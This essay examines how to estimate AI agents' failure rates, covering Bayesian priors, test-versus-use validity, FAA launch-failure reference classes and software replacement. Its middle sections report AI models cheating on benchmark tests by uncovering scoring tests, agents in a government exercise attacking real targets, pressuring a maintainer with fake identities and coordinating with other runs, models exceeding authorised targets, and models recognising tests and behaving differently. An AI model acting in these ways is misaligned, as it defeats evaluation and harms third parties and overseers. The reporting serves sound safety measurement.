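The obvious remedy, requiring beliefs to match known frequencies, still leaves someone to choose which frequencies. Based on the earlier figures of 5%, 10% and 30% for the file-deleting defect, an assessor could be 95%, 90% or 70% confident before any tests that the new agent doesn't have it. After 1,000 clean tasks that could have revealed the defect, conservative Bayesian inference gives a worst case of about 19, 39 or 137 failures from it in a million tasks. The method accounts for the assessor's ignorance of how often a defective agent fails, but it does not narrow the disagreement between the classes.

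Other ways of finding a prior have the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which systems count as similar. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of "previous similar systems". Zhao and colleagues would start from the fraction of similar systems with similar proofs of safety that turned out to have no safety faults.

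De Finetti could reply that he never promised a correct prior, and that people who start from different ones will come to agree as results accumulate. This is a good reply for the agent's ordinary failures, provided people agree about which tasks are exchangeable and their priors don't rule out the true rate. But few results have accumulated for a new system, and Hájek's objection seems right there.

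### Ranges instead of single values

Some Bayesians respond by giving a range instead of a single figure. In the theory of imprecise probability, an assessor holds a set of priors, updates each one, and reports the lowest and highest results. She could say that the probability of the file-deleting defect was between 5% and 30% before the tests, without claiming to know which reference class is right. Conservative Bayesian inference already works like this, except that the assessor reports only the worst result.

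Reporting a range is more honest than choosing 10% arbitrarily, but the assessor still has to choose which priors to include. If she includes every beta distribution, the set contains the prior of the engineer who is almost certain that the agent will fail, and others that are even harder to shift, so the top of the range stays at 100% however many tests the agent passes. If she includes only priors that carry as much weight as two imaginary tasks, 1,000 clean tests give a range from 0 to 0.2%. With priors that carry as much weight as 100 imaginary tasks, the top of the range is about 9%. So she has to decide how much weight earlier evidence deserves, which was also the difficult part of partial pooling. The insurer still has to turn the range into one premium.

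### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. He rejects the idea that there are true probabilities, and also the idea that a probability has to be somebody's belief. The actress Angelina Jolie said that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Höltgen thinks it was right to call this her own risk, as long as everyone remembers that it depends on the method. Another doctor could use other features, or a different table for the same features, and get a different risk.

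On his account, such numbers are useful when they are calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities over a set of cases add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose the insurer covers 20 agents with web access and gives each a 5% probability of having the file-deleting defect. She expects one defective agent, and if six have the defect, her premiums will be far too low. A method that predicted 30% for each would have been calibrated on these agents, even though 5% is calibrated on language models as a whole.

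Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about. Past results give some reason to trust that expectation. He shows that if a method's average error over a large population is 20 percentage points, at most about 0.4% of samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points. Applying this result to future cases assumes that they resemble a random sample from the same population.

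That is a good answer for an insurer who covers hundreds of similar agents, because she can say which set of cases her income depends on and check her predictions against it. It doesn't work as well for a developer with one unprecedented agent. Two methods that give figures of 5% and 30% for this agent can each have a good record on their own set of cases, and the developer can't tell from those records which method to use.

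Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for on a few predictions about especially grave events, such as the choice of a cancer treatment. He suggests being more risk-averse in such cases, and maintains that a method's good record still gives at least a small reason to trust its next prediction. He also connects the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which nobody can put a probability on an event, with the absence of any prediction method that people trust.

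## Whether tests stand for real use

On all four views, the developer can count how often the new agent fails at its own tasks, but the 1,000 clean tests are good evidence about the million customer tasks only if the two sets of tasks belong in the same reference class.

Somebody also has to decide what to count, and with recent AI models that decision has changed published figures enormously.

### Cheating on the tests

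METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. (It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.)

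The model often cheated. For example, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests used to score its work, and in another task extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. When METR (2026) counted these attempts as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the time horizon was over 270 hours. When it left them out, the time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

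METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants the job done. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. A model probably cheats most on tasks where it is stuck, so the remaining tasks would also be easier than the original set. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

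Suppose a reviewer now finds that the invented agent passed 30 of its 1,000 tests by looking up the answers in a file the testers had left accessible. Its failure rate is 3% if those 30 count as failures and zero if they count as passes. Customers' tasks don't come with answer files, so customers need to know how the agent would have done on those 30 tests without one. Nobody knows, so the testers can report only that it would have failed between 0 and 30 of the 1,000 tests.

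### The software around the model

A model cannot do much without a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players have to work out the rules themselves, and people can solve every game.

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its best score was 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Those two scores come from different settings for how hard the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% and 98.6% when both use the maximum setting, so changing the harness cut the gap to a perfect score from 37.3 points to 1.4.

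OpenAI had noticed something similar two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol finished all six levels once a different harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed the conversation.

Reporters then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

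ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A customer needs the rate for the harness they will use, which may be neither of these. The effect of a setting is also hard to predict. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off but only 17.5% at the low reasoning setting.

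Trials of the model GPT-6 Astra belong together only if it ran with the same harness and settings. Littlewood's advice to treat a repaired program as a new one should apply here too. If the developer of the invented agent rewrites its memory software after the 1,000 tests, those tests were trials of a different system.

### Per use or per year

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the choice of event matters greatly. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But the probability could refer to harm from one interaction with the system or from at least one interaction during a year.

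Suppose an agent causes harm once in a million uses and customers use it a million times a year. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the year is about 63%, the same as for the earlier agent that failed at random on one task in a million. With 100,000 uses a year, the chance would be about 10%, and with ten million it would be over 99.99%. A developer who tells a regulator that the probability of harm is 0.0001% and a critic who says it is 63% can both be right, because the first figure is for a single use and the second is for a year of a million uses.

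This matters because the Act lets companies make some of these assessments themselves. A company whose system falls in a listed high-risk area can avoid the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a company picks the interpretation that suits it. They add that a company could collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

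The upper bound from earlier removes most of the incentive for that second trick. Ten tests without a failure leave a 95% upper bound of about 26%, compared with 0.3% after 1,000, so a company that had to report the bound would look worse the less it tested. The bound doesn't help with the choice between giving a failure rate for one use and giving one for a year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which seems easy here because, if the uses are independent, anyone who knows the rate per use and the number of uses can calculate both.

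### Failures that come together

The uses may well not be independent, because customers run copies of one model, usually with the same harness. Whatever makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

Suppose the invented agent fails only when a popular payment website changes its form, and all 1,000 copies that use the site that day then pay the wrong person. If this happens once in a billion tasks, the average failure rate is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one failure in a million tasks falls from 63% to about 0.1%, and failures come a thousand at a time. An insurer expects one claim per million tasks in both cases, but in the second she needs enough money to pay a thousand claims at once.

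Tests are also less informative about failures of this kind. If the developer ran all 1,000 tests on one afternoon, those tests amount to a single trial of what happens on a day when the website changes.

A shared request can have the same effect as a shared website. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own probability of producing a bad output. For n requests with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

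1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

They found that much of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities of failure. The 63% calculation still holds if customers choose their requests independently, because then only the average matters. But people copy requests from each other. Suppose one wording makes the agent fail half the time and one customer in 500,000 uses it, which averages to one failure in a million. If a popular newsletter then recommends the wording and 10,000 customers try it, about 5,000 of them will see a failure.

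Copies of a model can also influence each other directly, and this has already happened in a government test.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven AI models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

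Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. These figures don't establish how often AI agents do such things.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which is not how the public gets these models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem unsolvable without going beyond the task, though some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

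The 8.2% is also an average over models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had incidents in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the combined figure would have been higher, even with the same models.

Even the interval is doubtful, because it assumes independent runs. AISI counted 19 separate unsanctioned actions, but most of them came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left. Later agents found and used them. An early misbehaving run may therefore have made later ones more likely, so the 122 runs contain less information than 122 independent runs would. They do show that this behaviour is possible,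 but a single run would have been enough for that.

OpenAI built a test to check whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's figure for Sol was one run in 35, or about 3%. The two tests used different tasks and counted different things as a transgression, so neither result refutes the other. But someone looking for "the rate at which Sol exceeds its authority" could cite a serious organisation for either 3% or 48%.

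### Models that recognise a test

A shutdown valve works the same way whether an inspector or an emergency triggers it, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use if its input reveals that it is being tested.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from real use or a test, a method Joe Needham and colleagues had used in 2025. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records in each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the records from real use. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying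 out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also checked the model's written reasoning for cases where it brought up the idea that it was being tested. In tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, GPT-5.2 did this in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests. In real use, it did so in 0.018% of samples.

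Awareness of being tested can develop without anyone training for it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a part of its earlier model o3's training that was meant to improve the model's abilities. The share of samples containing a remark that o3 was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of training included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Bronson Schoen and colleagues had found in 2025 that such remarks influenced how often the finished o3 misbehaved. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations with a later model, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of turns.

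Recognition could ruin the 3/n bound. Suppose the invented agent fails once in 10,000 tasks when it thinks it is in a test and once in 100 when it doesn't. Suppose also that it recognises 99% of tests, and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The failure rates are then

in tests: 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02%

in use: 0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.95%

The agent has an 82% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it does, its developer would calculate an upper bound of 3,000 failures in the million customer tasks, but customers would see about 9,500. A million more tests of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because they would only measure the failure rate in tests more precisely.

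An engineer who knows that a system can behave differently in what looks like a test cannot judge tests and customer tasks exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem does not apply to the two combined. On the propensity view, the failure rate depends partly on whether the task looks like a test. The views mostly agree here. The disagreement is over how large the effect is for a particular system, and argument alone can't settle that.

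Some tests probably make a model look worse than it is in use, because customers may never recreate the test conditions. The cheating METR saw exploited weaknesses in a test environment, and AISI's agents faced a hard puzzle with their filters switched off.

### Forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues also checked how well test results match what a model does after release. They studied four releases of the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or falsely claiming to have used a tool, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

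Instead of writing test questions, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies, and the share that misbehaved served as the forecast. After the release, the same grader went through real conversations with the new model. The comparison with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave, is striking. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

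| Type of content | Failures on challenging prompts | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Real use per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The challenging prompts cannot directly estimate how often something happens, and OpenAI did not design them to. In those tests, GPT-5.4 failed about two and a half times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in real use it produced violent content one-eighth as often as sexual content. The prompts also did not reliably show changes in the real rate. The rate of extremist content in real use rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while both models scored 0.0% on the prompts. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed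 by at least half, the challenging prompts predicted the right direction 7 times, and the forecasts from real conversations did so 12 times.

Those forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. But the real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so anyone who knew which kinds of misbehaviour were common could get a high correlation. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, and the forecasts helped mainly where the rate had changed a lot.

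The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the software in the simulation and in the released product, even though the same company ran both. Without those differences, they estimate that their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

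Forecasting from real conversations also requires assuming that users will keep asking for similar things. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a release than between releases. A single failure rate for GPT-5.2 in use is therefore an average over weeks with different rates. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

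The mix of requests does not have to match perfectly, though. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent conversations. This helps outside auditors, who can't see the company's records.

For the invented agent, the comparison is less encouraging because it acts on websites and files instead of only writing replies. Letting an untested agent make real payments to see whether it makes mistakes would be unsafe. Williams and colleagues tried having another model imitate the responses of tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past tool responses, a model trying to pick out the real version was right only about half the time. However, they had the full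 code for those tasks, while a developer doesn't have a copy of every website that customers will send the agent to.

### Counting failures after release

The surest way to find the failure rate in real use is to thoroughly check a random sample of real tasks. If the developer reviews 10,000 of the million customer tasks, chosen at random, and finds five failures, the estimate is 500 in a million, with a 95% interval of about 160 to 1,170. Since the sample comes from real use, nobody has to judge whether the tasks resemble it.

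Rare kinds of task will still have few examples. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests grouping interactions by meaning when data are scarce, but acknowledges that this assumes each group's members are equivalent. This is the reference class problem again, though the developer can now test the assumption by collecting more examples from the group.

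By the time the million tasks are over, customers have already experienced the failures. Software companies limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few users first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending the new version 5 to 10% of requests, watching for 24 to 48 hours, and going back to the old version if results get worse. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) explains that this is worth doing even after good test results because a change can do well on a chosen set of examples but badly on the unusual documents that real users bring.

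If the developer released the agent for 5% of the million tasks and counted no failures in those 50,000, the upper bound would fall from 3,000 failures in a million to 60. That holds only if the developer picks the tasks at random and checks for failures, since customers who never notice a deleted file won't complain. Two days are also too short to catch failures that happen at the end of the month, or when the payment website changes its form. For failures that affect many copies at once, the number of days matters more than the number of tasks.

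Developers who update their products every week will be tempted to skip this step and rely on tests. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) sets out what would justify that. Past changes to the product must show that when a change improved the test score, it also improved results for users; agreement between the tests and human judges about individual answers is not enough. The next change must also come from the same class as those past changes, which Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, calls the strongest assumption in the paper. A rewritten prompt may well belong in the same class as a hundred earlier rewritten prompts, but a new model with web access probably doesn't.

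Noisy measurements can hide a strong relationship between test scores and effects on users. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true effect on the test score explains 60% of the variation in the true effect on users, but the figure in the company's records is only 24% because both the tests and the trials with users are imprecise. Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy. The relationship there was weak even though the measurements were precise, and under the rule, all 183 went to a trial with real users.

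Even if tests have predicted effects on users well, that record goes out of date. Once a company starts releasing changes on test results alone, it stops measuring their effect on users, so it will not notice if the tests stop predicting that effect. Schultzberg proposes running user trials on a random sample of the changes that passed.

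## Whether the record of earlier systems carries over to a new one

A rocket's first complete test is its first flight. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, requires a failure probability before then, because a failed rocket can fall on people. For a vehicle that has flown fewer than twice, eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires the estimate to account for the outcomes of all earlier vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances".

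Federal law requires a reference class but leaves companies and the FAA to decide which rockets belong in it. In 2000 the FAA proposed to avoid the problem by giving every new rocket a 31% probability of failure for its first 15 flights and 10% for the next 15. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) replaced that proposal with figures that depend on who built the rocket.

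### One rocket and six failure rates

The guide draws on a study of new rockets launched around the world between 1980 and 2002. Developers who had never had a successful launch failed 8 times in 11 attempts. Those who had already produced a rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less failed 5 times in 18.

Twenty years later the FAA published new counts in a draft circular, *Probability of Failure Analysis*. New operators had 19 failures in 67 attempts on the first two flights of their new vehicles. The FAA then split these flights into "high", "medium" and "low" groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle used a new engine.

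Suppose a start-up has built its first rocket, with a brand-new engine, and that a failure would cause 0.0003 casualties among the public on average. Multiplying this by the failure probability gives the expected casualties per launch, which the regulation limits to one in 10,000. (Real calculations do this separately for each phase of flight and each kind of failure.)

| Class | Failures | Rate | Expected casualties in 10,000 launches |
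|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier success, 2005 guide | 8 in 11 | 73% | 2.2 |
| Experienced developers, 2005 guide | 5 in 18 | 28% | 0.8 |
| All new operators, draft circular | 19 in 67 | 28% | 0.9 |
| "High" group, draft circular | 10 in 14 | 71% | 2.1 |
| "Medium" group, draft circular | 4 in 27 | 15% | 0.4 |
| "Low" group, draft circular | 5 in 26 | 19% | 0.6 |

The start-up may launch if it belongs with new operators in general but not if it belongs in the "high" group, although the rocket and the people under its path are the same in both cases.

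The 28% figure appears twice, once for experienced developers and once for newcomers. This is less contradictory than it looks, because the two documents define their groups differently. The draft's "high" group is probably the closest match to the guide's developers without a success, and the rates for those two groups nearly agree. However, some launches may be in both counts, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

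### Deciding which rockets are alike

In 2005 the FAA listed five things that might make two rockets similar: their design, how their makers developed and tested them, the experience of the team, the operator's earlier results with similar vehicles, and the country. It admitted that there were too few launches to sort them by all five. The invented agent had the same problem when it combined two classes, because no earlier case belonged to both.

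The draft circular's longer list covers the vehicle, the approach to reliability and the organisation. For example, companies that prefer to "fail fast" generally lose more of their early rockets than those that try to remove weaknesses before launch, as US government programmes traditionally did. A company can't inspect its rivals' safety practices, so the FAA suggests using outward signs such as the value of the cargo, since customers are unlikely to put an expensive satellite on a rocket they don't trust.

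An operator may also use different reference classes for different phases of a flight. For a winged spacecraft returning from orbit, the operator can use the record of capsules for the phase when loads are highest, but not for the glide, because capsules don't glide. This is a sensible way to get more out of a small record, because two very different vehicles can still be alike in one respect.

An analyst can also give each earlier flight a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how similar it is to the new system. Suppose the start-up's analyst gives the 14 flights in the "high" group full weight. If she gives the other 53 a weight of 0.1, the failure probability is 56%, and if she gives them 0.5, it is 36%. Weights avoid an all-or-nothing choice of class, but she and the FAA can disagree about weights as easily as about classes.

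The FAA suggests, as one of its criteria, that a vehicle with a high failure rate should count as more similar to others with high rates. This seems doubtful because it could lead an analyst to count the same failure twice. If the start-up loses its first rocket and the analyst moves it to a worse class for that reason, she should not also add the loss to its record.

### Checking that the groups really differ

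The FAA says an operator should check whether a criterion, however plausible, creates groups with different failure rates. The circular's example represents uncertainty about each group's rate with a beta distribution, adding half a failure and half a success to the counts. The "high" group becomes Beta(10.5, 4.5), and its curve barely overlaps with the others. The "medium" and "low" curves overlap so much that the FAA does not treat them as separate classes. The "low" group failed slightly more often than the "medium" one, and on these distributions there is about a two in three chance that its true rate is higher.

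If 14 of the 67 flights were chosen at random, they would include ten or more of the 19 failures only about once in 5,000 draws. But an analyst who tried thousands of ways to split the flights would eventually find one this striking by chance, so the FAA also wants a logical reason for each criterion. Its example of a criterion without such a reason is putting every fourth flight in a separate class.

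This check removes much of the apparent choice between classes. After merging the "medium" and "low" groups, new operators fall into two classes, one with 10 failures in 14 flights (71%) and the other with 9 in 53 (17%). The 28% rate for all new operators is an average of these two very different groups, so the start-up shouldn't use it if it knows which group it is in. Salmon's rule for dividing classes follows the same reasoning, and there are enough data here to apply it. The uncertainty is still large, because 10 failures in 14 flights are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from roughly 45% to 90%.

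### A margin for small classes

The 2005 guide adds a margin for the uncertainty of a small count. For a rocket that has flown fewer than twice, it recommends the upper end of a 60% confidence interval, which leaves 20% on either side. For the 8 failures in 11, the upper end is about 86%, compared with the observed 73%. At that failure rate, there would be a 20% chance of seeing 8 or fewer failures. For experienced developers, the same method raises the rate from 28% to about 40%. With 0.0003 casualties per failure, this would raise the expected casualties from an experienced developer's rocket from 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000 launches, which is over the limit.

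The margin is larger for smaller classes. It adds 13 percentage points for the class of 11 launches but would add only about 6 for the class of 67. A company that narrowed its class to three successful earlier rockets would therefore have to use a failure rate of 42% instead of zero. This removes much of the benefit of picking a flattering class. It doesn't correct for picking the wrong class, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance in the results of the rockets in the class.

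### When the rocket has its own record

Once a rocket has flown twice, the regulation requires the estimate to account for its own flights. In the 2005 guide, the estimate is then based on those flights instead of the rocket's class. Two successes give a failure probability of 28%, one success and one failure give 50%, and two failures give 72%, regardless of who built the rocket. Two successes would therefore lower a newcomer's estimate from a starting figure of 86% to 28%. The FAA could adjust these post-flight figures within limits, for reasons such as the quality of the engineering.

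In the draft circular, the FAA says operators should normally keep using the record of similar vehicles alongside the new vehicle's own, because two or three flights are too few to rely on alone. A common way to combine the two records is Bayesian updating. If the start-up begins with the "high" group's distribution, two successful flights reduce its failure probability from 70% to 62%, and ten reduce it to 42%. If it begins with the distribution for all new operators, ten successes reduce it only from 29% to 25%.

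An estimated failure rate of 42% after ten perfect flights is hard to believe, since a rocket that failed that often would have about a 0.4% chance of such a run. The calculation gives each flight by an earlier company the same weight as one of the start-up's own, whereas partial pooling would usually give it less. The FAA's cruder solution is to drop the similar vehicles once the rocket has flown often enough to show that it is different.

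There is also a check for predictions that are too optimistic. When a rocket fails, the operator counts the flights since the failure before it and should reconsider its method if

flights between the two failures < 1 / (1.5 × predicted failure probability)

For a predicted probability of 8%, the right-hand side is 8.3, so two failures eight or fewer flights apart would trigger a review. But if 8% is right, about 49% of failures will come that soon after the previous one, and if the true rate is twice as high, about 75% will. The check is therefore a reasonable reason to review the prediction, which is all the FAA intends, but weak evidence that the prediction was wrong.

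This only helps if people agree on when a modified rocket is still the same rocket. According to the FAA, the step from SpaceX's Falcon 1 to the Falcon 9 was large enough to make the earlier record irrelevant or less relevant, and so was the later upgrade of the Falcon 9 to version 1.1. A redesigned joint, an improved guidance program or a repair after an accident usually isn't a large enough change. A vehicle assembled from stages that have all flown before, but never together, can also count as new.

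As far as the public record shows, the circular is not yet final. FAA (2025) invited comments until 24 September 2025, and in April 2026 the FAA's list, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, still did not include it. Even a final version would be voluntary guidance, whereas the regulation is binding and now covers all launch licences, as FAA (2026) announced in March. The five changes described in ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* do not change the requirement about similar circumstances. That requirement could change in 2027, when the FAA plans a broader overhaul, according to Ryan's (2026) *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*.

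### Replacing software with a better version

The FAA lets a rocket keep its record after a repair, while Littlewood advised cautious assessors to start counting again after any repair to a program. Starting again seems wasteful if the old version ran well for years and the new one is probably better. Regulators in other fields accept comparisons with an earlier system. In the United States, a new medical device can qualify for simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires a modified railway system to be at least as safe overall as it was before.

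*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much such an argument can support. In the simplest case, the old version's failure rate is known to be one in 1,000. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, she can claim one in 1,000 for it too. If she is only 90% certain, the worst case is about one in ten, because her remaining 10% doubt allows for the new version failing every time.

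Tests quickly rule out a version that always fails. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The table compares her worst-case failure rate with the estimate of someone who ignores the old version and starts from a uniform prior.

| Clean tests of the new version | Worst case, using the old version's record | Uniform prior, ignoring the old version |
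|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old version's record makes a large difference after ten tests but almost none after 1,000, and further tests barely change her worst case. She never said how likely the old version was to have a failure rate below one in 1,000, so she has no basis for claiming that a version merely "no worse" than it has a rate that low. If she were also 50% confident that the old version had no faults, 10,000 clean tests would bring the worst case down to 37 failures in a million.

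An assessor's estimate of a new version's failure rate can be too optimistic even if she is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this can happen when she uses her beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one and then updates on the tests.

For example, suppose the old version fails either once in 10,000 tasks or once in 100, and the assessor thinks both equally likely. The new version then passes 1,000 tests. If she uses the same two rates for the new version, the tests almost rule out one in 100, and she expects about 100 failures in a million tasks. But perhaps the developer's changes improved only the bad case, from one in 100 to one in 1,000. A version that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, so they don't rule it out. She should then expect about 360 failures in a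 million, a higher figure than before, because the improvement made a bad version harder to detect.

The effect can grow as tests accumulate. In one example that Littlewood and colleagues calculate, the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the new version passes 100,000 tests. The worst case is 26 failures in a million, while the shortcut would give about 9.

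The assessor also has to justify her confidence that the new version is no worse. Repairs succeed more often than they do harm, which supports confidence above 50%, but the authors know of no case in which anyone has stated such a figure. If the specification is wrong, a new component can meet it better than the old one did and still make the whole system less reliable.

The same problem arises when old software moves to a new setting. Engineers reused part of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance equipment in the Ariane 5, wrongly believing that conditions on the new rocket would be no more demanding. The first Ariane 5 failed soon after launch. The developer of the invented agent would be relying on a similar assumption if it connected its old model to customers' bank accounts for the first time.

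### Versions that keep changing

Some systems change so often that no version builds up much of a record. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, update the software while they test it on public roads. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a fatal crash could lead to a redesign that makes the data on fatalities obsolete.

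Researchers used the trend in how often human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars, over 51 months of tests, to forecast later takeovers. Rather than trust any one formula for the trend, they compared past forecasts with what had happened and adjusted later ones for the errors. This seems the right approach for any series of versions, because it measures how well the earlier record carries over. However, they warn that fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean a safer car, because as the software improves, the person behind the wheel may trust it more and notice danger less.

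Partial pooling can also miss a trend, because it ignores the order in which a developer built its systems. The developer's five earlier agents failed between 5 and 50 times in 1,000 tasks each. If the worst came first and each later agent improved, a reasonable guess for the sixth would be five failures or fewer. If the worst came last, perhaps because each agent took on harder work, the guess should be 50 or more. Partial pooling gives the five agents' average, 20, in both cases.

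### Successive AI models

An AI model's predecessor can be a fairly good guide to the new model's rate of ordinary misbehaviour in conversation, as Williams and colleagues found with ChatGPT. But a forecast that assumes each rate will stay the same will miss any change, such as the rise in extremist content between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The record is much less helpful for agents that go beyond their instructions. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in OpenAI's test of whether a model exceeds its authorised target, the rate fell from 48% for Sol to zero for Astra. Predictions for Astra based on Sol's rates would have been far too low on AISI's test and far too high on OpenAI's, even though the same company released both models within a few months.

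A likely reason is that some failures require skill. Suppose two models both attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but the older one succeeds in 21% of its attempts and the newer one in 97%. They then complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, even though the newer model is no more likely to attempt one. Other failures, such as misreading an invoice, come from a lack of skill and should become rarer as models improve. So a rival company's equally capable model may sometimes be a better reference class than the developer's own previous one.

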